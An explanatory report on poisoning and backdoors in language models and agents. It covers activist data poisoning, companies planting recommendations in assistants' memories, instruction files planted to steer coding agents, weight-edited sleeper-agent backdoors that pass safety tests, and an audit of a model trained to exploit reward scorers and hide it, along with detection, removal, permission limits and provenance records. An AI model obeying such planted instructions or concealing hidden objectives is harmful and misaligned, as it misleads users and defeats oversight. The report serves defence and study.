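Researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists spoil training data, in January 2024, before the current campaign against chatbots began. It makes barely noticeable changes to pictures that teach an image generator false associations, so that it draws a cat when asked for a dog, for example. The researchers demonstrated this on image models they had trained on altered pictures themselves. There seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator, and it was never meant for language models.

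In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that aims to make future models less useful by feeding them bad information. One of its projects is Poison Fountain, the source of the deliberately faulty code that mostly passed StarCoder2's filters. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, quoting The Register, reports that the organisers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to this material. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, five people run the project, and some of them work for large American AI companies.

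Text from such tools has reached Common Crawl, and one page has reached the FineWeb corpus. Nobody appears to have shown that a production model got worse as a result. Outsiders would struggle to measure this because they have no copy of the model trained without the faulty text.

Souly and colleagues' experiment inspired the organisers. According to Briefly's extract, it showed that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. But that experiment planted a backdoor, and faulty code scattered across the web has no trigger. The code's effect therefore probably depends on its share of the training text, as in Halder and colleagues' experiments, so activists would need a great deal of it. They also have to publicise their web addresses to recruit helpers, which makes it easier for developers to exclude those addresses from the training data.

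### Companies and assistants' memories

The evidence is better for companies that try to plant recommendations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February on a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This targets the assistant's memory, not the model's training, so it is not data poisoning in the strict sense.

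Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive requests, companies tried to store whole passages of advertising copy. Free tools for making such buttons help explain how the practice spread to so many unrelated companies. The search of email traffic could have missed companies whose buttons appeared only on websites.

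These figures count attempts, and the researchers don't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. They write that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. They also suggest that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust comments strangers leave there, but give no example.

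The harm is hypothetical too. Microsoft's researchers observed attempts to plant recommendations, but not a purchase. Microsoft opens its account with a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory, and then states, "This isn't a thought experiment," but the supplier is fictitious. It presents its other examples, such as a small business that fails after following biased investment advice, only as potential harms.

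The figures have already changed in retelling. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of requests.

### Tampered files and datasets

Many developers download models and datasets from public libraries, the best known being Hugging Face. Attackers have used these libraries, but the confirmed cases mostly involve ordinary malware. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes this from poisoning. Malware in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads the model, whereas a backdoor is part of the model's behaviour.

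*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious model files that security researchers found in public libraries in 2024. Zhang and colleagues mention another case on Hugging Face, known as nullifAI, in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*, a newsletter article about a 2026 break-in at the company, explains that a data file can also cause malicious code to run because of how the surrounding system processes it. All these attacks target the computer that opens the file, and none depends on what a model has learned.

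Security companies sometimes use such cases as evidence of data poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* states that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and gives two examples. One is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. The other is a study in *Nature Medicine* in which the researchers themselves replaced 0.001% of the training tokens. Neither involves an outsider changing a deployed model through its training data.

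A backdoored dataset in a public library would be a closer example. In *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), a blogger claims to have uploaded a dataset of 1,000 clean code examples and 50 backdoored ones. It was supposedly downloaded 2,400 times over six months before it disappeared. The amount of poison is plausible, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant a different backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the dataset's page no longer exists, and the blogger illustrates the story with an AI-generated mockup. Even if the story is true, the download count doesn't show how many people trained a model on the data or whether any model learned the backdoor.

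### Staged and real attacks on coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) is one of two pieces of work that Microsoft published in November 2026 on backdoors in agents that write and run code. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make malicious code run on a user's machine. Microsoft classes the article as research, and judging by its summary, which mentions no attack on anyone, it warns of a possible attack rather than reporting a real one.

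The other project, Lazarus, was a staged demonstration. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the researchers gave a model a backdoor by editing a small part of its weights, without retraining it. The agent behaved normally in standard safety tests but ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. An attacker would need to alter the stored model, for example through a compromised account, so posting text on the web would not be enough. Pogorelec and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

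Real attackers also targeted coding agents in 2026, but with simpler methods. According to the security company StepSecurity, on 5 June somebody used a contributor's account to add files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. The files made malicious code run automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. Hours later, GitHub, which hosts the code, disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds.

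*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) covers two more cases, both from October. For about 11 hours, the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Backdoored" here means that the extension contained malicious software, not that anyone had altered the model. In the other case, somebody planted an instruction file in a Downloads folder in an attempt to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package.

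None of these attackers had to wait months for a developer to train a model on their text. Attacks on training data may therefore be rare partly because easier methods work. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs similarly told The Stack that it would be incredibly difficult to break into Google's or OpenAI's training data, but much easier to poison the outside sources that their models search.

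### No confirmed backdoor in a leading laboratory's model

A brief search of public sources on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a leading laboratory's pretrained model. The closest is a claim about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports what it calls a real-world example of data poisoning. Pliny, who uses a pseudonym, publishes a GitHub collection of jailbreaks, which are requests that get a model to ignore its restrictions, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a short request that alluded to Pliny's work got DeepSeek's R1 to drop its restrictions, apparently without R1 searching the web. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection.

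DeepSeek may well have trained R1 on the collection, because it was public. But the writers don't show that the collection caused R1's behaviour. They had no similar model trained without it for comparison, and they don't report how many times anyone tried the request, how often it worked, or any confirmation from DeepSeek. A simple check would have been to send R1 the same request but refer to an invented collection. If R1 had still dropped its restrictions, weak safety training would have been a likelier explanation.

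Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator also mention a prediction from July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models. The timing fits R1, but it would fit any other model released that winter. It is also unclear whether this was poisoning, since people publish jailbreaks for others to use, and a crawler can collect them without anyone intending it.

Pliny did claim to have planted instructions on the internet for a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. But Pliny said the model had found them with its search tool, so Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that he would call the attack indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same pages.

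Lakera, another security company, nevertheless presents the DeepSeek claim as an established incident. It also says that the poison was hidden in code comments, but Figueroa and Pliny had described a public collection of jailbreaks.

### How much the lack of reports proves

The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if people usually found backdoors and reported them. Suppose that attackers have planted n backdoors, and that each has an independent chance d of becoming public. Then

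P(no public reports) = (1 − d)^n

If there were ten backdoors and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be only 0.1%. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be 60%, and the lack of reports would be weak evidence that the backdoors didn't exist. Nobody knows how likely a backdoor is to become public, but there are good reasons to think the chance is low.

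*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security of AI-written code, concludes that developers struggle to detect a backdoor that came from a dataset or from somebody else's checkpoint, and struggle even more to get rid of it. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the usual model-file scanners check only for code that runs when the model loads, not for backdoors in the weights. Outsiders can't search a company's private training data, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly.

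Vectra AI checked surveys and analysts' reports and found no figure for how common data poisoning is. Microsoft could count attempts to plant memories because it could read the instructions in the links. So the public record may contain many more cases of memory planting and malware than of backdoors partly because backdoors are harder to detect.

The lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. Users would soon notice if a popular model started producing gibberish or abuse in ordinary conversations, as they did with Tay. An attacker also risks exposing a backdoor each time they use it, so one used against thousands of people is much less likely to have escaped notice than one that nobody has triggered yet.

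## Tests of methods for finding and removing planted behaviour

To counter planted behaviour, a developer can screen the data before training, examine the trained model, retrain it to remove any such behaviour, and limit what it can do once people use it. Researchers have tested methods of each kind, nearly always on backdoors that they or other researchers had planted.

### Screening the data

A screening program gives each document a suspicion score and flags those above a cutoff. The score might measure how improbable the text is, which would flag gibberish. In fine-tuning data, it might measure how closely an answer resembles others, because examples that plant a backdoor often share one unusual response.

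The main difficulty is that poison is so rare. Suppose that a corpus has 150 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. These figures are invented for the example, though 250 is the number that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. The filter would flag

0.9 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents, and 0.001 × 149,999,750 ≈ 150,000 clean ones

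Only about one in 670 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

But the developer could delete everything the filter flagged without reading it, and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in any of Souly and colleagues' models. An attacker who expected the filter would have to place about 2,500 documents to get 250 past it. So a filter far too inaccurate to prove an attack could still make one require ten times as many documents. Deletion would do more harm if the false alarms were concentrated in one kind of text, such as unusual code or a language with few web pages.

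The 90% figure is the weakest assumption in the example. The public filters for StarCoder2 barely distinguished Poison Fountain's faulty code from ordinary code. Those filters were designed to improve quality rather than catch attackers, and one designed to find poison might do better. But none of the data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested reliably prevented innocent-looking text from planting preferences.

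### Looking inside the model

After *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tried to recognise the same backdoors from the models' internal activity, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), its researchers compared this activity when a model's answer to a general question was "yes" and when it was "no". One such question was whether the model was doing something dangerous. The difference gave them a direction, d, and they scored the activity h on any new prompt by how far it pointed that way:

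score = d · h

The probe's score separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts almost perfectly. In a random pair with one prompt of each type, the one that set off the backdoor would score higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour to build the probe.

However, a probe of this kind can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. It could monitor a model in use, but tests before release would miss the backdoor unless the testers happened to include the trigger. Anthropic also built the backdoored models itself, and the way it trained them may have made the difference unusually easy to detect.

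In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the six questions from Anthropic's work to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. They pushed the models' internal activity along the direction that the questions gave, which worked no better than pushing it in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because a signal can reveal a backdoor without controlling it.

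The research was a response to the difficulty of checking "abliterated" models for backdoors. These are models whose weights somebody has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Individuals upload most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because abliteration changes the weights anyway, a user can't treat changed weights as a sign of a backdoor.

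### An audit and a scanner

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

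This was a fairer test than most because the auditors had not planted the behaviour. But it was easier than finding a backdoor, because the teams knew there was something to find and the hidden objective affected ordinary answers, so they could see signs of it without a trigger.

Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, released in February 2026, searches for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to produce fragments of memorised text, then tries pieces of them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to change which earlier words the model draws on and make its next words unusually predictable. The scanner can therefore be used without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

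Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so backdoors that produce insecure code, which can take many forms, are harder to find. None of the backdoors tested came from a real attack, so its success rate against real attacks is unknown.

In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They built a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and tried to recover the triggers from the weights alone. Some of the backdoors made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

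They first compared the internal direction associated with refusing in clean and backdoored models, but found little difference. Next they tried about 12,000 vocabulary tokens one at a time. In most models, the planted single-token trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the crude poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the real trigger ranked near the middle.

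Two methods that searched for the most effective wording found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. The most successful method also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The backdoors were simple, and Hughes and colleagues expect methods that fail on them to fail on more sophisticated ones. They could easily tell, however, that something was odd about the models. A developer might reject such a model without learning its trigger, though a careful attacker would try to avoid leaving these signs.

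### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Clean training alone does not reliably remove backdoors, which faded in some experiments but survived or returned in others. In November 2026, the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported on three more precise methods from that year in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*.

The one that assumes least comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. The defender needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Li and Kim compare their method to vaccination. They make several pairs of copies of the suspect model and fine-tune both members of each pair on the same clean text, but also plant a new backdoor in one of them. Every pair gets a different trigger and behaviour. Subtracting the weights of one copy from those of the other leaves the change that the new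 backdoor caused:

Δᵢ = (weights of backdoored copy i) − (weights of clean copy i)

Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out. Li and Kim then score each small part of the network by how much the new backdoors changed it and how consistent the direction of change was. They reset the highest-scoring parts of the suspect model and repair its fluency with about 200 clean examples.

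The researchers tested this on two Llama 2 models that they had poisoned with five published attacks. The table gives results for backdoors that made the models refuse ordinary requests. Each figure is the share of answers to prompts containing the trigger that showed the planted behaviour, averaged over the five attacks.

| Weights in the model | What the defender could change | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Li and Kim's method |
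|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | All weights | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | Added weights only | 82.0% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| 13 billion | All weights | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
| 13 billion | Added weights only | 87.7% | 69.9% | 12.9% |

For the undefended larger model, Li and Kim print an average of 84.75%, but their five separate results average 87.7%.

The method worked much better than clean fine-tuning, though the larger model still misbehaved on about a quarter of triggered requests when all its weights were treated. The method did little harm to most abilities. In a test on a different backdoor, the smaller model solved 23.0% of school mathematics problems before poisoning, 13.6% after poisoning and 17.6% after all its weights were treated.

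One of Li and Kim's own checks weakens their explanation. They scored parts by consistency because they expected different backdoors to share a signature, but in the case they checked, scoring by consistency alone left an attack success rate of 77.0%. Scoring by the size of the changes alone left 10.3%, and using both left 10.7%, so size accounted for nearly all of the removal. Planting more backdoors did help, lowering the rate from 40.9% with one to 10.7% with six.

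One defence is to plant known backdoors in a model and use them to help remove unknown ones. This method makes no assumption about the wording of the trigger, but assumes that an unknown backdoor uses much the same parts of the network as the planted ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) provides some support for this assumption. It gave models eight backdoors of four types and found that training away one also weakened others. *Backdoor Collapse* plants known backdoors so that unknown ones cluster with them, then retrains the model. It reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after retraining.

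*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also plants a backdoor and then removes it. The method relies on similarities between backdoors for the same task, so it might work less well if the defender's backdoor produces an insult and the attacker's writes insecure code. The defender may therefore still have to guess what the attacker's backdoor is meant to do, even without having to guess its trigger.

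### Other removal methods and what they leave behind

In another method that SecurityLab describes, the developer lets the model learn from the suspect data during fine-tuning, but steers any backdoor into a separate block of the network and switches that block off before release. Across four model families, three types of attack and two types of task, the attacks' success rate usually fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method can't help someone who receives the model after training.

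The remaining method, also by Li and Kim, works on adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA fine-tuning produces. It removes the directions in those weights that carry the backdoor, which reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to under 10% without retraining. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also edits weights, but assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can observe the backdoor operating. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak and Szablewski (2026) used a special form of LoRA that makes it easier to isolate the part of the adapter responsible for the backdoor. Cutting out that part removed the backdoor without making the models worse at following instructions, though Masiak and Szablewski had poisoned these models themselves.

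Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined what such edits leave behind. They began with a simple version. If B is one of the adapter's matrices and u is the direction, of length 1, in which a trigger mainly changes the adapter's output, then

B′ = (I − uuᵀ) B

has nothing left along u. This edit cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 0.0% on 1,000 test samples. The defender did not even need the trigger to find u. Adding a polite phrase such as "thank you" to ordinary requests revealed nearly the same direction, because the adapters had concentrated their changes in it. One model spread the backdoor over several directions, and there the simple edit failed.

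Fu and Gao then trained the treated models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked again in 91.7% to 100% of tests for most of the methods they compared. These included Li and Kim's adapter method, NEEDLE and *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model's internal activity as it runs. In a clean model given the same training, the backdoor worked in 0% of tests. So the treated models had kept something that made the backdoor easier to relearn.

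This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the clean model also reached 100% after a second pass. An attacker who can train the model on five chosen examples therefore doesn't need the remains of an old backdoor. Some of the tests also used only 12 prompts each. The result matters more to a developer who cleans a model and then unknowingly fine-tunes it again on data that still contains a few of the poisoned examples. Fu and Gao's improved method held the backdoor at 0% after the first pass and 43% after the second.

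### Limiting what the model can do

A developer who can't find a backdoor can still limit what it could do. For an agent handling one request,

P(harm) = P(trigger appears) × P(agent attempts the harmful action, given the trigger) × P(the system carries it out)

Screening and retraining aim to lower the second probability. Permissions lower the third, which depends on the action rather than its cause. An agent without network access can't connect to an attacker's computer, whether a backdoor, a planted document or an ordinary mistake led it to try.

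Hu and colleagues' largest agent wrote the planted command in about half of single tries with the ordinary trigger. If a rule or person stopped nine out of ten such commands (an invented figure), the command would run in about 5% of tries. Permissions can best prevent harms like the one Minnich and colleagues describe, in which malicious code runs on a user's machine.

Asking a person to confirm risky actions helps because someone outside the model makes the decision. How much it helps depends on whether that person understands the request and reads it carefully, and people who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them. Fixed restrictions don't depend on anyone's attention. A developer could let an agent edit files in one folder, block it from installing software, and require confirmation for only a few other actions. However, these restrictions reduce the useful work the agent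 can do alone.

Software can also check actions before they happen. Fu and Gao tested a filter that analyses the structure of code written by a model and blocks dangerous operations. It stopped all the harmful code in their tests, across six ways of disguising it. But they had chosen both the harmful code and the disguises, and such a filter can only block operations its designers thought to forbid.

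Limiting a model's permissions offers little protection when the harm is in the text it writes. An assistant needs no special access to recommend the Tarnbeck kettle, and a coding agent can write subtly insecure code within its permissions, which a programmer may then accept.

### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

When Anthropic published the 72-model experiment, it argued that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Once a crawler has copied a page into a corpus, the attacker can't change that copy. The developer can try several methods in turn, and can run newer scanners on the same model as they are released. If a scan turns up a possible trigger, the developer can test it immediately. Good records of where the data came from would help the developer find related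 documents.

Hughes and colleagues are much less optimistic, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Such a backdoor shows no sign until the trigger appears. Every model also has many harmless responses that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for it, so a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would produce countless false alarms. Attackers can also test their text against public filters and scanners before posting it, and they need only one backdoor to escape notice.

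Li and Kim removed most of the effect of several backdoors without identifying them, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. But they knew that the models contained backdoors, and they could measure whether the treatment had worked because they knew the triggers. A real defender could apply the same treatment but would have no way to tell whether it had removed a backdoor, missed one or been used on a clean model.

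A defender's chances also depend on what they can access. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights but not the training data, as is usual for someone who downloads a model. The supplier may have deleted the poisoned examples, or may be the attacker. A company that trains its own model on web text is better placed because it has both the data and the weights, and an outside attacker can't hide either from it. The three successful teams in the 2025 audit had that kind of access, while the team that failed had only the access of an ordinary customer.

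## What records of data origin can establish

A provenance record shows where a piece of training data came from, who has held it and how it was changed. For a web page, it might include the address and crawl date, the archive that kept the page and the company that downloaded it. It would also list text extraction, filtering and any rewriting by a language model.

### How the tools work

A checksum, or hash, is a short number that a program computes from a file. In a common type, SHA-256, the number has 256 binary digits, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of them. The person who lists a file publishes its checksum, H. Anyone who downloads the file later can compute the checksum again and test whether

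H(received file) = H(listed file)

If the checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical, because a different file would match by chance only about once in 10^77 tries. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the published checksum can still pass this check. A digital signature makes this harder, because the publisher creates it from the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved this exact version.

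NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed log of changes that people can add to but not alter. One way to build such a log is to put the previous entry's checksum into each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

If someone alters an old entry, the later checksums no longer match. The agencies also want everyone who revises a dataset to sign the new version, and they want developers to abandon a training run if the database fails its check.

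Dated snapshots record what a page contained on a particular day. Dataset documentation describes where the data came from and how the developer processed it. No calculation can confirm this documentation, so readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

### The tools against the demonstrations

| Record | What it can establish | Case it would help with | Case it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file hasn't changed since somebody listed it | An image replaced after its domain expired | A false edit already present in the official copy of Wikipedia |
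| Signature | Somebody with the secret key approved this version | A tampered copy of another developer's model | A dataset whose own publisher added backdoored examples |
| Dated snapshots | What a page contained on certain days | A comment posted just before a crawl | Propaganda that has been online for years |
| Documentation | Where the developer believes the data came from | Training data written by a model that later proves to be compromised | A source that the developer left out or never knew about |

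Checksums would stop the attack on expired links that Carlini and colleagues described. But if a page was already poisoned when somebody first copied it, the copy will pass every later check. In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues describe comparing checksums as a basic integrity check and warn that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult.

Nobody keeps a trusted original of the whole web, so the NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sites. For example, a developer might accept an image's caption only if it appears with the image on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison all of them. This rule would have excluded Germain's hot dog ranking while it was on only one page. It would work badly against propaganda, because it would favour widely repeated text, such as the Chinese state media articles that Waight and colleagues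 found copied across many sites.

A web address is also a poor guide to who wrote the text. A newspaper's site may carry comments from strangers under its articles, and if a record gives only the domain, those comments appear to be the newspaper's own text. To separate the two, a developer would have to record the source of each passage.

Developers who train on text written by another model need a record of that model, because subliminal learning can pass a teacher model's preference to a student model through numbers that look harmless. Besides the teacher's name, a useful record would include its exact version, the model it was built from and the prompt, since the teacher's prompt and starting weights both affect what a student learns. The record wouldn't reveal a hidden preference, but if somebody later discovered one, the developer would know which other models to test.

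A developer who finds one suspicious document can use records to look up everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. This is probably the best reason to keep them. Records could also settle some disputes. DeepSeek's records would show whether it trained R1 on the public collection of jailbreaks. A dated copy of the Hugging Face dataset that a blogger claims to have poisoned would show whether the backdoored examples existed. Neither would show how the text affected a model, and records rarely reveal why somebody posted a text.

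### Filtering by origin

Developers can also use records before training to decide what data to leave out. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues propose three ways to deal with planted comments, but they did not test any of them.

A developer could treat comments separately from the rest of the page when extracting text, and either remove them all or filter them more strictly by quality or age. This addresses the weakness of filters that score a whole page at once. The developer would lose few pages, but the software has to recognise comments on sites with very different designs. Forum pages consist mostly of visitors' posts, so removing those would leave almost nothing.

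Another proposal is to flag pages that let people post without an account, or give them less weight. The cost in pages looks small. Combining the researchers' two counts, such pages make up about

0.034 × 84,429 / 372,883 ≈ 0.8%

of crawled pages. Suppose that a developer kept only one in ten of them, chosen at random. The corpus would lose about 0.7% of its potential pages. An attacker who relied on open comment forms and wanted 250 comments in the corpus would have to post about 65,000 instead of 6,500. That is a cheap way to make an attack ten times as much work, but the attacker could avoid it by creating accounts on other sites.

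The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages with new comments. Every lively discussion would trigger the flag, so the flag can't identify an attack. A developer could instead hold back new comments until a later crawl, which would give moderators time to delete some of them. But this would delay the model's training on recent events, and a patient attacker could post earlier.

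None of these proposals would stop people who publish on their own sites, as the Pravda network and the makers of the anti-AI tarpits do.

Graf and colleagues also suggest that site owners require accounts, limit how fast people can post and look for repetitive comments. About 79% of the pages they counted that accept comments without an account run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could do more than many developers working separately.

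### What filtering would cost

The 0.8% figure is an average over all crawled pages, and nobody seems to have measured the loss for each language. The loss could be much larger for a language whose speakers write mainly on forums and small blogs. Models for small languages are more exposed to poisoning, and their developers may also have the least text to spare.

Filtering can also increase the influence of those who remain. In the corpus that Li and colleagues examined, state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. If a filter removed half of the other Uyghur pages (an invented figure) and kept all the state media, the state media's share would rise to

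17.8 / (17.8 + 41.1) ≈ 30%

A government can easily sign its articles and keep a stable web address. Someone who criticises that government, or describes an embarrassing illness, may have good reason to post anonymously. Requiring an account doesn't necessarily exclude such writers, since many sites accept pseudonyms, but it discourages people who fear the site could identify them. If developers treat a known author as a sign of quality, their models will learn less from people who can't safely give their names. Applying stricter rules only to comments would do less damage than using a list of approved sites.

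### What official documents ask for

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is voluntary. In its notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The NSA and its partners recommend that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data for malicious or inaccurate material not use it until there is some way to establish trust. But they concede that prescribing exact filtering methods is impractical, and describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor".

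The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this does little against backdoors, though it may still help against poison without a trigger. The agencies also suggest that abrupt changes in a system's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered would cause neither kind of change.

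The NIST taxonomy defines attacks and surveys defences but sets no requirements. In early December 2026, NIST's website still listed the March 2025 edition, which predates the 72-model experiment.

One of the duties in the EU's AI Act names data poisoning, but it does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, need measures against the poisoning of data and models. The legal text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's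 *Article 15* gives a date of 2 August 2028. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the security rules for general-purpose models.

A separate duty already requires developers to publish a summary of training content for general-purpose models released in the EU since 2 August 2025. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers should name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

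These summaries are mainly for people who want to enforce copyright and other rights, and they would be of limited use in tracing poison. A developer doesn't have to list individual pages, and 250 planted documents on small sites could easily fall among the 90% of domains left out. The domain list covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf, so a developer that takes its web text from Common Crawl can name that archive instead. A developer has to name private datasets from other suppliers only if their use is publicly known.

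For synthetic data, developers have to name any model on the market that generated it and describe other models in general terms. This helps, but the template doesn't require the prompt. It also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, and that exclusion might cover the rewriting of web pages. The mandatory sections also leave out documents that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them, so a summary would not normally help anyone investigate one that was planted.

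Few developers had complied by early 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an extensive search, ending on 12 January, that found only five summaries, none from a major developer. The European Commission could not yet enforce the duty then, so the number may have risen since. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reported the start of enforcement, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August. The Commission can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not plan to check whether particular content went into a model.

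### Checking a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model without its training data can use a checksum and signature to check that the weights are those the publisher released, and can scan the file for ordinary malware. These checks don't show whether the publisher trained the model on poisoned text, knowingly or not.

Testing a model's abilities doesn't help much either. When Hu and colleagues tested their 4-billion-weight models after pretraining, the poisoned ones averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, the agents with the more effective poison wrote exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

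The user can read the model's documentation, if there is any. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual description of a model and its training. The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data also covers open models, but a company that modifies someone else's model only has to name the original and describe the data it added. If the original is an older model with no summary, most of the training data remains undocumented.

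The NSA and its partners advise users to ask for formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this a weak guarantee, because a developer that never looked for poison could honestly give it. The agencies also say developers should ideally describe their filtering and provide test results. This information would be more useful, since a user could see how much poison the filter caught in a trial and which kinds it missed.

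Publishing the corpus would let outsiders search it for suspicious text, but would not prove that the developer trained the model on exactly that corpus. Somebody could try to check by repeating the training, but few users could afford to, and the resulting model might not be identical.

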